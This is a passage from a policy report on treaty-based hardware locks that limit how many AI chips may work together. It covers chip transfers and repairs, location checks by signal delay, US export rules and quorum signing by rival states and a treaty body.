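Yet the issuer could learn little from these records about what the chips were computing. *OmniPilot* searched 500,000 job records for signs of vLLM, a common program for running language models, and could identify only 903 such jobs. The records included details such as how busy the chips were and how each job ended, but not which model the job ran. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) likewise concludes that cloud providers can't currently verify the details of a customer's work without looking at the customer's code or data. The issuer would therefore collect commercially sensitive information that was only weak evidence of forbidden training.

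An issuer could reduce the risk by asking only for chip identities and deleting old records after a set time. It would still have to know which chips were working together at any moment, because it could not apply the size limit otherwise.

### Leaving the limit to the chips

An adjustable cap would remove the need for this record by having the chips enforce the limit themselves. The scheduler would send every chip in a new job the same list of members. Each chip would refuse any list above the cap and check that its partners were genuine and had the same list. It would then agree on new keys with them, which it would have to delete before joining another job.

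The provider could then run a job of any permitted size on any free chips, and the issuer would sign a message only to change the cap. But the issuer would have no independent list to check the chips' reports against. A chip with a broken lock could also work with any group in the building, whereas in a fixed group it would endanger only that group. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists both parts of the task as unsolved: proving remotely which chips belong to the same cluster, and restricting how chips may be combined.

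A pool approved in advance is a middle option between a fixed group and an adjustable cap. The issuer might sign a list of 8,192 chips and require that no working group have more than 1,024 chips and that no chip belong to two working groups at once. The scheduler could then form groups within the pool without further signatures. If the scheduler sent conflicting membership lists to different chips, those chips would not work together, as with mismatched fingerprints in a fixed group.

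A pool wastes much less capacity than separate groups. Eight groups of 1,024 chips can run only eight 600-chip jobs at once, but a pool of the same 8,192 chips can run 13. The pool also needs fewer spares: about 27 if replacements take a week to arrive, compared with seven for each of the eight groups, or 56 in total.

The drawback is that only the chips themselves enforce the size limit inside the pool. If somebody broke the locks on all 8,192, they could form one cluster eight times the permitted size, although locked chips outside the pool would still be unable to join it. An owner might also benefit from regrouping chips very quickly even with their locks intact, which a later section covers. Until somebody has tested chips that can enforce these rules, a treaty should probably lock each group once and accept the idle capacity.

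If pools became practical, inspectors could still check how a provider had used them without seeing each job as it started. Petrie and Aarne suggest in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that chips could store logs locally for use after an incident, like an aircraft's black box, or release them to regulators after a delay. A pool's log might need to record only the size of each working group and when it formed and dissolved.

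## What must be checked when chips move to another site or owner?

Chips stay in the same building when a cloud provider reassigns them, but when an owner moves them, sells them or sends them for repair, up to four facts can change: the group's membership, the chips' location, their owner and the country whose laws apply. A re-pairing permission needs to record only the membership, because the chips can't enforce the other three by themselves. The issuer should keep those three in a register and check them before signing the permission.

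Nobody seems to have published a transfer procedure for locked chips, so the one here extends the replacement procedure described earlier. Some of its parts already exist in methods for locating chips, export law and arms control.

### Which facts change

| What the owner does | Membership | Location | Owner | Applicable law | What the issuer signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves a whole group | Same | Changes | Same | Changes if the group crosses a border | A lease renewal, after a location check |
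| Sells a whole group in place | Same | Same | Changes | May change if the buyer is foreign | A lease renewal, after a check on the buyer |
| Splits a group on one site | Changes | Same | Same | Same | One permission that names both new groups |
| Sells some used chips | Changes | Usually changes | Changes | May change | A release, then an admission |
| Returns a failed part for repair | Changes if the chip leaves the list | Changes | May change | May change | A replacement, then a release if the old chip works again |

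A group that moves as a whole keeps a valid list, so the lock alone would let it start work at the new site without anyone's approval. If the chips can measure time while they are switched off, a lease as short as seven days will run out during most long journeys, and the issuer can check the new location before renewing it. The new country may also have a lower limit on group size. If the limit there is 512, a group of 1,024 chips would have to split before resuming work.

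When a group splits, both new lists should be in the same permission, so that every chip can check that it is on exactly one of them. If a group of 1,024 chips splits into two groups of 512 and each keeps the old limit of 1,024, each could add another 512 chips. The issuer should lower both limits to 512 unless the owner has a good reason to add chips.

The owner matters separately from the location because some laws depend on where a company or its parent is based. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for advanced chips meant for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. This applied even where BIS was not enforcing certain licence requirements based on the chips' destination. Selling a group could therefore change which rules apply to it, even if no chip moves.

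### One sale, from notice to admission

Suppose a cloud company wants to sell eight working chips from group 40, which has 64 members, to a university abroad. The university wants to add them to its own group 75. The transfer could go like this:

1. **Notice, day 1.** The seller and the buyer both sign a request that names the eight chips, the two sites and the planned dates. The issuer checks that the chips belong to group 40, that group 75 has eight free places, and that the parties have any export licence they need.
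2. **Release, day 3.** The issuer signs a new list for group 40 without the eight chips, and the 56 that stay change their keys. Each departing chip deletes its old keys, permanently records that it belongs to no group, and signs a statement to that effect.
3. **Transport, days 4 to 13.** The chips travel in sealed crates, switched off.
4. **Arrival check, day 14.** The university installs the chips. Each one proves its identity, attests to its firmware and answers timed signals that show roughly where it is.
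5. **Admission, day 15.** The issuer signs a new list for group 75 that includes the eight chips.

A sale is easier to control than a failure, because a working chip can confirm its own departure. The seller should not ship anything until the issuer has all eight statements. The issuer should also not sign the admission until the arrival check. If it signed both changes on day 3, the chips could join group 75 wherever the owner took them.

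Transport is the hardest step to monitor because a chip without power can't respond to signals. US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). But if the tracker is in the crate, a thief could remove the chips and send the crate on, so the arrival check has to test the chips themselves.

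Real sales often have more steps. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), that a new chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Each handover is an opportunity for smuggling. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, recommends that a single body know where each exported chip is supposed to be, however many times it changes hands. A treaty register would need the same rule.

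### While a chip belongs to no group

In this example, the eight chips belong to no group from day 3 to day 15. New chips also belong to no group from the day they leave the factory until they are first admitted to one. A chip without a group should be able to start up, prove its identity, answer location checks, install signed firmware and test itself, but it should not exchange data with other AI chips at high speed.

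It is less clear whether a lone chip should also do useful work. One chip is too slow to threaten a limit on training. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, it would need almost 800 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Letting it compute alone would also help buyers, who want to test used chips before they pay. However, a government more worried about theft might allow only a few hours of testing, so that a stolen chip would be nearly worthless. Testing the fast links between chips takes at least two chips, so the issuer could give repair shops and resellers small test groups with room for perhaps eight chips and memberships that lapse after a day.

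Many chips could be in this state at once. If one million locked chips were each resold after five years, about 550 would be sold every day, more than twice the highest estimate for repairs. If each chip then waited 12 days between release and admission, about 6,600 chips would be without a group on any given day.

Some released chips would sit in storage for a long time before reaching their new site. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for shipment to mainland China. Those chips have no lock, but a treaty would have to deal with similar stockpiles. The issuer could set a date by which each released chip must arrive at its new site, and send an inspector to count the crates if it doesn't.

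### Chips sent for repair

A repair return begins as an ordinary replacement. The failed chip then goes to a workshop, possibly in another country. If the manufacturer has already sent a replacement, it may keep the failed chip, repair it and supply it to someone else.

Suppose the workshop revives chip 17, which chip 903 replaced in group 40. Chip 17 was dead when its group excluded it, so it still holds the old list and should refuse to join any other group. The issuer would have to send it a separate signed release before a new owner could use it. If the workshop scraps the chip instead, the issuer still has to find a way to identify a dead chip.

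A healthy GPU that shares a board with the failed one goes to the workshop too. It should sign its departure before a technician removes the board. If that isn't possible, it can sign when the workshop first switches it on.

Export law already treats repairs somewhat differently from sales. The May guidance said that, until further notice, it did not require "bona fide operators" of data centres to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of their chips. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that BIS had not defined "bona fide operators". A treaty should define who counts as a repair shop, because otherwise an owner could call any shipment a repair.

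### Finding a chip by signal delay

No signal travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to reply limits how far away it can be. In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server sends a chip a random number and gets the signed reply 1 millisecond later, the chip is at most 100 kilometres away by fibre. Radio signals travel faster than signals in fibre, so a cautious inspector would allow 150 kilometres. If several servers in known places each time the chip's reply, the chip must be within the distance limit for every server.

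The owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't make the reply arrive sooner. A decoy near the server can't answer for the chip either, as long as the device identity key stays secret. This resistance to faking is the method's main advantage over satellite navigation. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the method as much less precise than GPS but difficult to falsify.

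Cables rarely run in straight lines, busy networks delay messages, and calculating a signature takes time. Each millisecond of signing adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance. Engineers could reduce this error by having the chip reply at once with a simple combination of the server's number and a secret number of its own, then sign both afterwards. CSET puts the best achievable accuracy at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is a round-trip error of about a third of a millisecond.

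A location check accurate to within twenty miles can show that a chip is in Germany and not in China, but it can't distinguish Hong Kong from neighbouring Shenzhen, or Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru. It also can't show which of two neighbouring data centres holds a chip.

The members of a locked group could help check where its chips are. Chips on the same fast network could time each other's replies, and a delay of 1 microsecond corresponds to only 100 metres. If the reply circuits are fast enough, the existing members could confirm that a newcomer is in the same hall. The distant servers would then have to locate only a few chips in each group. This is an inference from the physics, and the timing circuits would need testing.

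CSET compared signal timing with satellite positioning, inventory software and inspections by video, by post and in person. It found that only signal timing and in-person inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Its researchers also modelled costs in more than 10 million scenarios. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing in any of them. The researchers still recommend inspections to follow up suspicious cases, and they warn that the "significant shortcomings" of location checks have received too little attention.

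A chip that doesn't respond to the timing servers may be broken, in storage or held by a smuggler, and the checks can't establish which. They also don't show who owns the chip or who is using it over the internet. O'Gara and colleagues therefore describe a more modest use for the checks, as a cheap way for owners to show that they still have their chips.

The closest system in use is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US to use the software, but gave no start date. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery. Before that announcement, an Nvidia official said the location feature uses delays in communication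 with Nvidia's own servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The software runs on three generations of chips but provides cryptographic attestation only on the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

A treaty could hardly rely on timing servers run by the company that sells the chips. Even for export controls, CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as backdoors, which Nvidia denies. The parties to a treaty would probably want to run their own servers.

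### US law in early December 2026

The US is building a system to track exported chips, but its purpose is to stop chips from being diverted to countries or companies that are not allowed to have them. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS had no reliable way to know where chips went after the first export.

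The Chip Security Act would require a way to check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach it to the annual defence bill. The final text was due within days, and Congress still had to pass the whole package. Eastland's sources said the bill had changed very little in the negotiations.

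*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of the act's March version. Within a year of the act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, re-export from one foreign country to another, or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism could be software, a hardware feature or periodic on-site audits. Companies would have to tell BIS whenever the mechanism, after reasonable time for repairs, failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner could move incriminating chips before the auditors arrived.

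The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The March version would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. This may be the most useful provision for a locked group, because the record would contain most of what an issuer's register would, apart from the group lists. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify a treaty.

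The Commerce Department's November rule, already in force, is an "interim final" rule, which the department could issue without the usual advance notice and public comment. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* divides it into measures against smuggling, limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies, and tighter control over chips that foreign factories make for them. To curb smuggling, the rule requires sellers to have licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to obtain them, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

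Neither the act nor the rule limits how many chips may work together. The rental limit comes closest, but it applies only to computing power supplied to certain companies. The rule also doesn't apply inside the United States, and ChinaTalk warns that Chinese companies might rent chips in Virginia instead of Malaysia. Someone selling locked chips abroad would therefore need both an export licence and the issuer's permission.

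### Notifications under New START

The New START arms control agreement is a more direct precedent for tracking movements under a treaty. It took effect in 2011 and limited the US and Russia to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers each. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier that inspectors could read on site. Each country had to give at least 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left its factory, and generally had five days to report changes to the information in the treaty's shared database, such as a missile's new base.

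The same sequence would suit locked chips. A seller could give notice two days before a release, and the buyer could report the arrival within five days. The buyer's deadline would matter less than it did for missiles. A missile works whether or not its owner reports it, but a locked chip can't join its new group until the issuer has checked its arrival, so the buyer has a strong reason to report promptly.

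However, the two countries exchanged only about six notifications a day (more than 25,000 in the treaty's first 12 years), while one million locked chips could produce several hundred transfers and replacements a day. Advance notice was also useful partly because missiles are large enough for satellites to see, while a chip fits in a suitcase. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* notes that companies once had employees follow a production run to its destination and account for every sealed crate. This was expensive, and it is hard to do for millions of chips.

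Chips have two advantages that partly make up for this. They can sign their own notifications, which computers can check. Inspectors also don't need to find every missing chip, because one hidden chip can't train a frontier model, whereas one hidden missile can destroy a city. If an owner had secretly removed 1,024 of one million chips, inspectors who looked for 3,000 chips chosen at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. They would have to choose from the whole register at short notice, and rule out chips that were legitimately in transit or under repair.

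New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sending the treaty's notifications, and the US withheld most of its own from June. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia's missiles still worked after it stopped reporting, but if a state stopped reporting on locked chips, the issuer could refuse to renew their leases, and their fast links would shut down within days. States would be wary of giving any foreign body that power over their data centres.

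## Who should sign the permission?

How wary states would be depends on who holds the signing key. Published proposals barely address this. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, suggests that chips could run on licences from "the manufacturer (or a regulator)". *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* mentions a national regulator or a treaty body, and Petrie leaves the question out of the off-switch design. Nobody seems to have answered it for locked groups.

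Each of the three candidates has a serious weakness as the only issuer. A chipmaker has to obey its home government, a government could favour itself, and no suitable treaty body exists yet. The best arrangement is probably three signers, with approval from any two required for an ordinary change. One signer would sit in each of two rival blocs of states and the third at a treaty body. Chipmakers would supply evidence but have no vote.

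### Chipmakers

Chipmakers could start signing permissions sooner than anyone else, because they already have much of the information an issuer needs. Every Nvidia data-centre GPU gets a digital certificate during manufacture, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), and Nvidia's servers can check data that the chip has signed. A chipmaker also receives many failed chips under warranty, so it can compare an owner's claims with its repair records.

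A chipmaker may have power over the lock even if somebody else is the official issuer. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), the regulator's public key is part of the chip's firmware, and the chipmaker's signature protects that firmware from changes. Anyone with the chipmaker's signing key could therefore replace the regulator's key. Building the issuer's key into the circuits avoids this, but the chipmaker still designs the circuits. Petrie recommends that auditors check the design, then take apart a sample of finished chips to see whether they match it.

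Phone and car makers have shown that a manufacturer can approve replacements on a very large scale. In part pairing, a device checks a new part's identity and restricts the part, or displays a warning, unless the manufacturer's system has matched it to the device. Apple has done this with iPhone screens, batteries and face-recognition cameras. In Volkswagen Group cars, some replacement electronic units work only partly until a workshop connects to the manufacturer's server. Pairing makes stolen parts less valuable, but it also lets the manufacturer decide who may make repairs and with which parts.

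Two US states have restricted the practice. Oregon passed a law in 2024 that covers consumer electronics made from 2025, and a similar Colorado law took effect in 2026. Both laws broadly forbid manufacturers from using pairing to disable a working replacement part, make the device perform worse or show misleading warnings. Apple opposed Oregon's ban, citing security.

A locked group does what these laws forbid, because its members reject a working chip until somebody approves it. If such a law covered data-centre equipment, lawmakers would have to exempt locked chips. A chipmaker that issued the permissions would also have a conflict of interest. It earns more when an owner buys a new chip than when the owner installs a second-hand one, so it would have a reason to approve new chips faster. A treaty could forbid issuers from considering who sold or repaired a chip that passes the technical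 checks.

In an extreme case in Poland, security researchers reported in 2023 that software in trains built by Newag had stopped the trains from running after independent workshops serviced them. In one version of the software, replacing a particular component was enough to trigger the lock. Newag denied responsibility.

A chipmaker's keys also attract thieves. In February 2022 the group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and later published two of the company's code-signing certificates with their private keys. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, and criminals soon used them to disguise malware as Nvidia software. Microsoft could block the certificates on Windows computers, but a locked chip with the issuer's key built into its circuits could not simply block that key. A chip without a reliable clock might also accept an expired certificate.

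The thieves do not appear to have obtained the keys that protect GPU firmware. But one of their demands was that Nvidia remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its gaming GPUs, so an unpopular restriction on chips can motivate an attack. A year earlier, Nvidia had accidentally released a driver that lifted the same limit on one model. A sole issuer could make a similar mistake, and nobody else would be able to stop it.

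The biggest problem for a treaty is that each chipmaker answers to one state. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia is requiring some foreign cloud companies to use a location tool, which will verify their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. Nvidia also said it was working with Congress and the administration to protect the US advantage in AI. China would be unlikely to accept Nvidia as a neutral judge of its repairs, and the US would be just as unlikely to accept Huawei.

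### National authorities

Unlike a company, a government agency has the legal power to demand records, enter a data centre and prosecute an owner who lies about a failed chip. But it would need enough staff to use those powers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls the resources of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) "extremely constrained" and says that cracking down on smuggling has proved almost impossible.

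A treaty could have each country sign permissions for the chips on its own territory, but a government that wanted an oversized cluster could then approve one for itself. A maximum size built into the circuits would help, but the government could still accept false reports of failure, which the next section covers.

The alternative is for the exporting country to sign for every chip its companies sell, which would let it refuse to approve a rival's repairs. At a failure rate of 9 percent a year, a 1,024-chip group would use up seven spares in about four weeks. After a year without replacements, the group would have lost about 88 chips. A country with one million locked chips would be missing about 45,000 on average during that year, which would cost about $1.6 billion at $4 per chip per hour. The losses would be greater for jobs that need complete groups.

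Refusing to renew leases would do damage much faster than refusing repairs. With seven-day leases, every locked group in the country would lose its fast links within a week. If that left all one million chips idle, sixteen or seventeen days would waste as much chip time as a year without repairs. A treaty that protected only the right to repair would therefore still allow the more damaging refusal.

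Some US lawmakers already want to use maintenance as leverage. The proposed Match Act would press American allies to restrict both the sale and maintenance of advanced chipmaking equipment destined for China, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The Netherlands and Japan are home to major suppliers of this equipment. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, listed the Match Act among three chip bills expected to go into the Senate's annual defence bill.

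### China, Nvidia and the kill switch

China has already objected to much weaker powers than these. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip for the Chinese market. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator was concerned that the chips could be tracked and turned off remotely. The regulator's statement, quoted by TRT World (2025), noted that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips. It also claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips already had mature tracking and remote shutdown technology.

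The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting documents. According to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), Chinese law does not usually treat a summons as a penalty. Nvidia told a Chinese newspaper that its chips have no backdoors and give nobody a way to access or control them remotely.

Nvidia then argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips should never have a kill switch. The company warned that hackers and hostile states would exploit a kill switch, and that including one would destroy trust in American technology. It compared a kill switch to a car dealership keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cited the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993, with copies of the keys stored so that the government could gain access. Researchers found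 serious flaws in the chip, and many users distrusted it.

A lock on group membership would be less drastic than the switch Nvidia describes, because its rules would be public and a chip with a lapsed lease could still compute alone. But an outside body could shut down an owner's fast links against the owner's wishes, so much of Nvidia's objection still applies. Its worry about a "single point of failure" is easier to address, because several bodies can share control, though they have to be independent of each other. The Clipper system split each chip's key between two agencies, but both belonged to the US government.

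Current US proposals stop short of requiring a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by its supporters, quotes a clause under which the act cannot be read to require a mechanism, such as a kill switch, that may hinder a chip's functions. Representative Foster intends to go further with a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and require the chip to verify that licence, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). If the US government issued those licences, it would come close to being an issuer in the sense used here, and China would have a stronger reason for concern.

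### A treaty body

A treaty body would have no chips to sell and no AI programme of its own, so rival states could trust it more than they trust each other. It could also keep one register for all countries, which would make it harder to list the same chip in two groups.

An international issuer would first have to be created. Ansari describes proposals for international control of computing power as conceptual or in early negotiation. They include an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention began work in 1997, more than four years after states started signing the treaty. A treaty on AI chips might therefore need a temporary issuer until its permanent body starts work.

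Staffing would cost little compared with the chips. Keeping one desk staffed around the clock takes about five employees, allowing for weekends and leave. If each request took 15 minutes to review, 15 employees at three desks could handle 250 requests a day. If the body also employed 35 engineers, guards and managers, and each of the 50 employees cost $200,000 a year, the total would be $10 million a year. That is about 0.03 percent of the $35 billion a year that one million chips would earn if rented at $4 an hour each. Inspectors and secure buildings would add to this, but states already pay more than €150 million a year for the IAEA's nuclear safeguards.

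A more serious risk is pressure from powerful members. A large contributor could withhold its dues, and the host country could delay visas, cut off power or send police into the building. The body should therefore have signing equipment in at least two countries that are unlikely to act together. Even then, some states would never trust a foreign organisation with sole control over their data centres.

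### How quorum signatures work

A quorum signature avoids relying on any one issuer. In the simplest version, each chip stores the public keys of three signers and accepts a permission only if enough of them have signed it separately. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives a short program that ignores unknown signers, counts each authorised signer only once, and accepts the message when the count reaches the required number.

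The signers could instead share one key. In the earlier toy example, the issuer signed the message 2 by raising it to the secret power 7, which gave the signature 29. Suppose three signers hold the numbers 2, 4 and 1, which add up to 7. They each raise the message to their own number and get 4, 16 and 2. The product of these is 128, which leaves the same remainder of 29 when divided by 33. Together they have produced a valid signature without revealing their shares of the secret.

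This example needs all three shares, but other ways of splitting a key allow any two of three to sign. Separate signatures seem better for a treaty, because they show who approved each change. If a forbidden cluster were discovered, investigators would know which signers to question.

The required number of signatures determines who can cheat and who can block a change. The table assumes that each signer is reachable 99 percent of the time and that their outages are independent.

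| Signatures required | Who can approve a forbidden change | Who can block a legitimate change | Enough signers reachable | Time without enough signers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | Any one signer | Only all three together | 99.9999% | 32 seconds a year |
| 2 of 3 | Any two together | Any two together | 99.97% | 2.6 hours a year |
| 3 of 3 | Only all three together | Any one signer | 97.0% | 11 days a year |

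With three signers, the chance that all three are reachable is 0.99³, or 97.03 percent, and the chance that exactly two are reachable is 3 × 0.99² × 0.01, or 2.94 percent. The chance of reaching at least two of the three is therefore 99.97 percent.

Theft follows the opposite pattern. If each key had a 1 percent chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that somebody could forge permissions that year would be about 3 percent under the first rule, 0.03 percent under the second and one in a million under the third.

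Requiring all three signatures would let any signer veto another bloc's repairs for as long as it liked. Outages are a lesser concern. Eleven days of them a year would do little harm if each lasted only a few hours, since a group with spares can wait a day or more for a permission.

Requiring only one signature has the opposite fault, because each bloc could approve its own excess. It also makes conflicts likely. Two honest signers who had lost contact with each other could approve different changes to the same membership version, which would split the group. Requiring two signatures means that any two valid permissions share at least one signer, who can refuse the second request.

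The figure of 99.97 percent is too optimistic in one respect, because a rival bloc may refuse to help even when its computers are running. A bloc would then depend on its own signer and the treaty body, which would both be reachable at once only 98 percent of the time. If each of them ran two independent machines, either of which could sign, the figure would rise to 99.98 percent. Shared faults would cause more trouble, since one bug could stop all three signers if they used the same software.

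If any two of three signatures are enough, and the signers are Nvidia, the US Commerce Department and a treaty body, the US government might be able to direct the first two and so have sole control over membership changes. This is the main reason not to make chipmakers signers.

### Proposals for approval by several states

The most detailed published discussion of shared control is about updates to the rules that a chip's guarantee processor enforces. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie suggest that every member of a small set of "approvers" should sign each change to the rules. The approvers would be major states or groups of states, and smaller states could share one approver. Each set of rules would expire after a fixed time, such as three months, unless a majority of approvers extended it.

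If every state had to approve a change, and the current rules stayed in force until all of them did, no state could impose new restrictions on the others or shut down everyone's chips by refusing to agree to an update. However, the most risk-tolerant state would decide how strict the rules could become. If new training methods made smaller groups necessary, the state that gained most from large groups could block the change.

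Aarne and Petrie point out that under majority rule with only three approvers, two could refuse an extension and make demands of the third. A majority could also write rules that seem neutral but target one country, for example by slowing down a type of chip used mainly there. With five approvers and a requirement of three, two could not block an extension on their own. But there would be more keys to guard, and states would have to agree on who gets the five seats.

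Allowing one approver to extend the rules alone would prevent this kind of blackmail, but it would make cheating easier. A state could agree to a stricter version, then secretly extend the old one for some of its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer version existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's key in a protected device that numbers everything it signs and does not sign conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research. For locked groups, such a device could enforce the rule against signing two changes from the same membership version.

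Leases raise the same difficulty. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough for a chip's operating licence, so the chip would be disabled only if all of them refused to sign. A state could then always renew the leases of its own locked groups. This would protect it from foreign pressure, but other states could not shut down its groups if it stopped reporting. Requiring two signatures seems better for enforcement, although some states might refuse to join on those terms.

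Guaranteeing a minimum level of service could make the terms easier to accept. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips might always be allowed to run if they can confirm that they are in a small cluster with slow outside links. For instance, a locked group whose lease has lapsed could split into sets of eight chips. These could still run many trained models, so hospitals and businesses would not lose every AI service in a political dispute. Aarne and Petrie expect this guarantee to be very difficult to build into early versions.

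*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* adds that different changes could require different numbers of signatures, and that an update could itself change who is allowed to sign. A treaty that may last for decades needs a way to change the signers, but this is also the most dangerous feature, because anyone who can change the list of signers can eventually approve anything.

### Key cards and key ceremonies

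Banks and other companies already use quorums to control replacement hardware. They keep their most important keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant computers that sign messages without releasing the key. Several of Entrust's nShield modules can share the same protected keys. A new or replacement module can join only after enough administrators, for example three out of five, have inserted their smart cards. This is similar to re-pairing, because failed trusted hardware has to be replaced and no single person can admit the replacement. A customer that loses too many cards can't add modules.

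A larger example is the root key of the internet's address system, which lets computers check that the top-level directory of internet names is genuine. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates these names, keeps copies of the key in security modules at two sites in California and Virginia. About four times a year, staff and outside representatives meet at one of the sites for a key ceremony. They follow a published script on camera, and at least three of the site's seven card holders normally have to take part.

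The people at the ceremony use the root key to approve a set of working keys for about the next three months, and another organisation uses those keys to sign routine changes to the directory. Under a treaty, officials from rival states could similarly meet four times a year to approve working keys, which computers would use to sign hundreds of permissions a day.

The ceremonies can also fail for mundane reasons. In February 2020 a safe would not open, and ICANN postponed the ceremony for several days while a locksmith drilled through the lock. Two months later, the pandemic kept most card holders from travelling. A small team held the ceremony with access keys that some card holders had sent in advance, and approved signatures covering nine months instead of three. Locked chips would need a similar reserve of signatures, because their leases could otherwise run out during a crisis.

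### Who does what

The treaty body's governing council would set the rules, such as the maximum group size, the evidence an owner must submit and the time allowed for an answer. The three signers would run computers that apply the rules to every request. Staff at the treaty body would look for anything unusual during the one-day review suggested earlier, but they would need to make a decision only in exceptional cases.

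Suppose an owner in the first bloc asks to replace a failed chip. The computers at the treaty body and in that bloc each run the automatic checks described earlier and confirm that the group stays within its limit. If nothing looks wrong, both sign. The second bloc receives a copy but does not need to approve the request, so it can't block the repair.

| Decision | Who must agree | How often, for one million chips |
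|---|---|---|
| Replace a failed chip | Two of the three signers | Up to 250 times a day |
| Renew a lease | Two of the three signers | 977 times a day, for groups of 1,024 renewed daily |
| Approve new working keys | Two of the three signers, at a ceremony | Four times a year |
| Change the maximum group size | All three signers | Rarely |

The exceptions would include an owner who reports far more failures than expected, a supposedly dead chip that answers a location check, and a fire that destroys half a group. Staff could ask for more evidence, send an inspector or approve a temporary replacement. They should not be able to override the size limit, even in an emergency, because anyone who could bribe or threaten an employee could then override it too.

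Each of the three signers should write its own checking software from the same public rules. This would cost more than sharing one program, but a mistake in one signer's program would be less likely to affect the others. Auditors would also have to examine the signers themselves (see the next section).

### Appeals

An owner whose request is refused needs a written reason and a way to appeal. An appeal panel could take a week or two to decide about a single chip, since a spare can usually replace it. If the refusal would stop a whole group, the panel should answer within a day.

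The panel should include people from both blocs and some from neither. It should not have a signing key, because a fourth key would be one more that could be stolen. If it upheld an appeal, the treaty would require the signers to approve the request. A signer could still refuse, but everyone would know that it had broken the rules.

A request that is still unanswered at the deadline should go to the third signer rather than count as approved. Otherwise, an owner could get any change through by disabling the issuer's network at the right moment.

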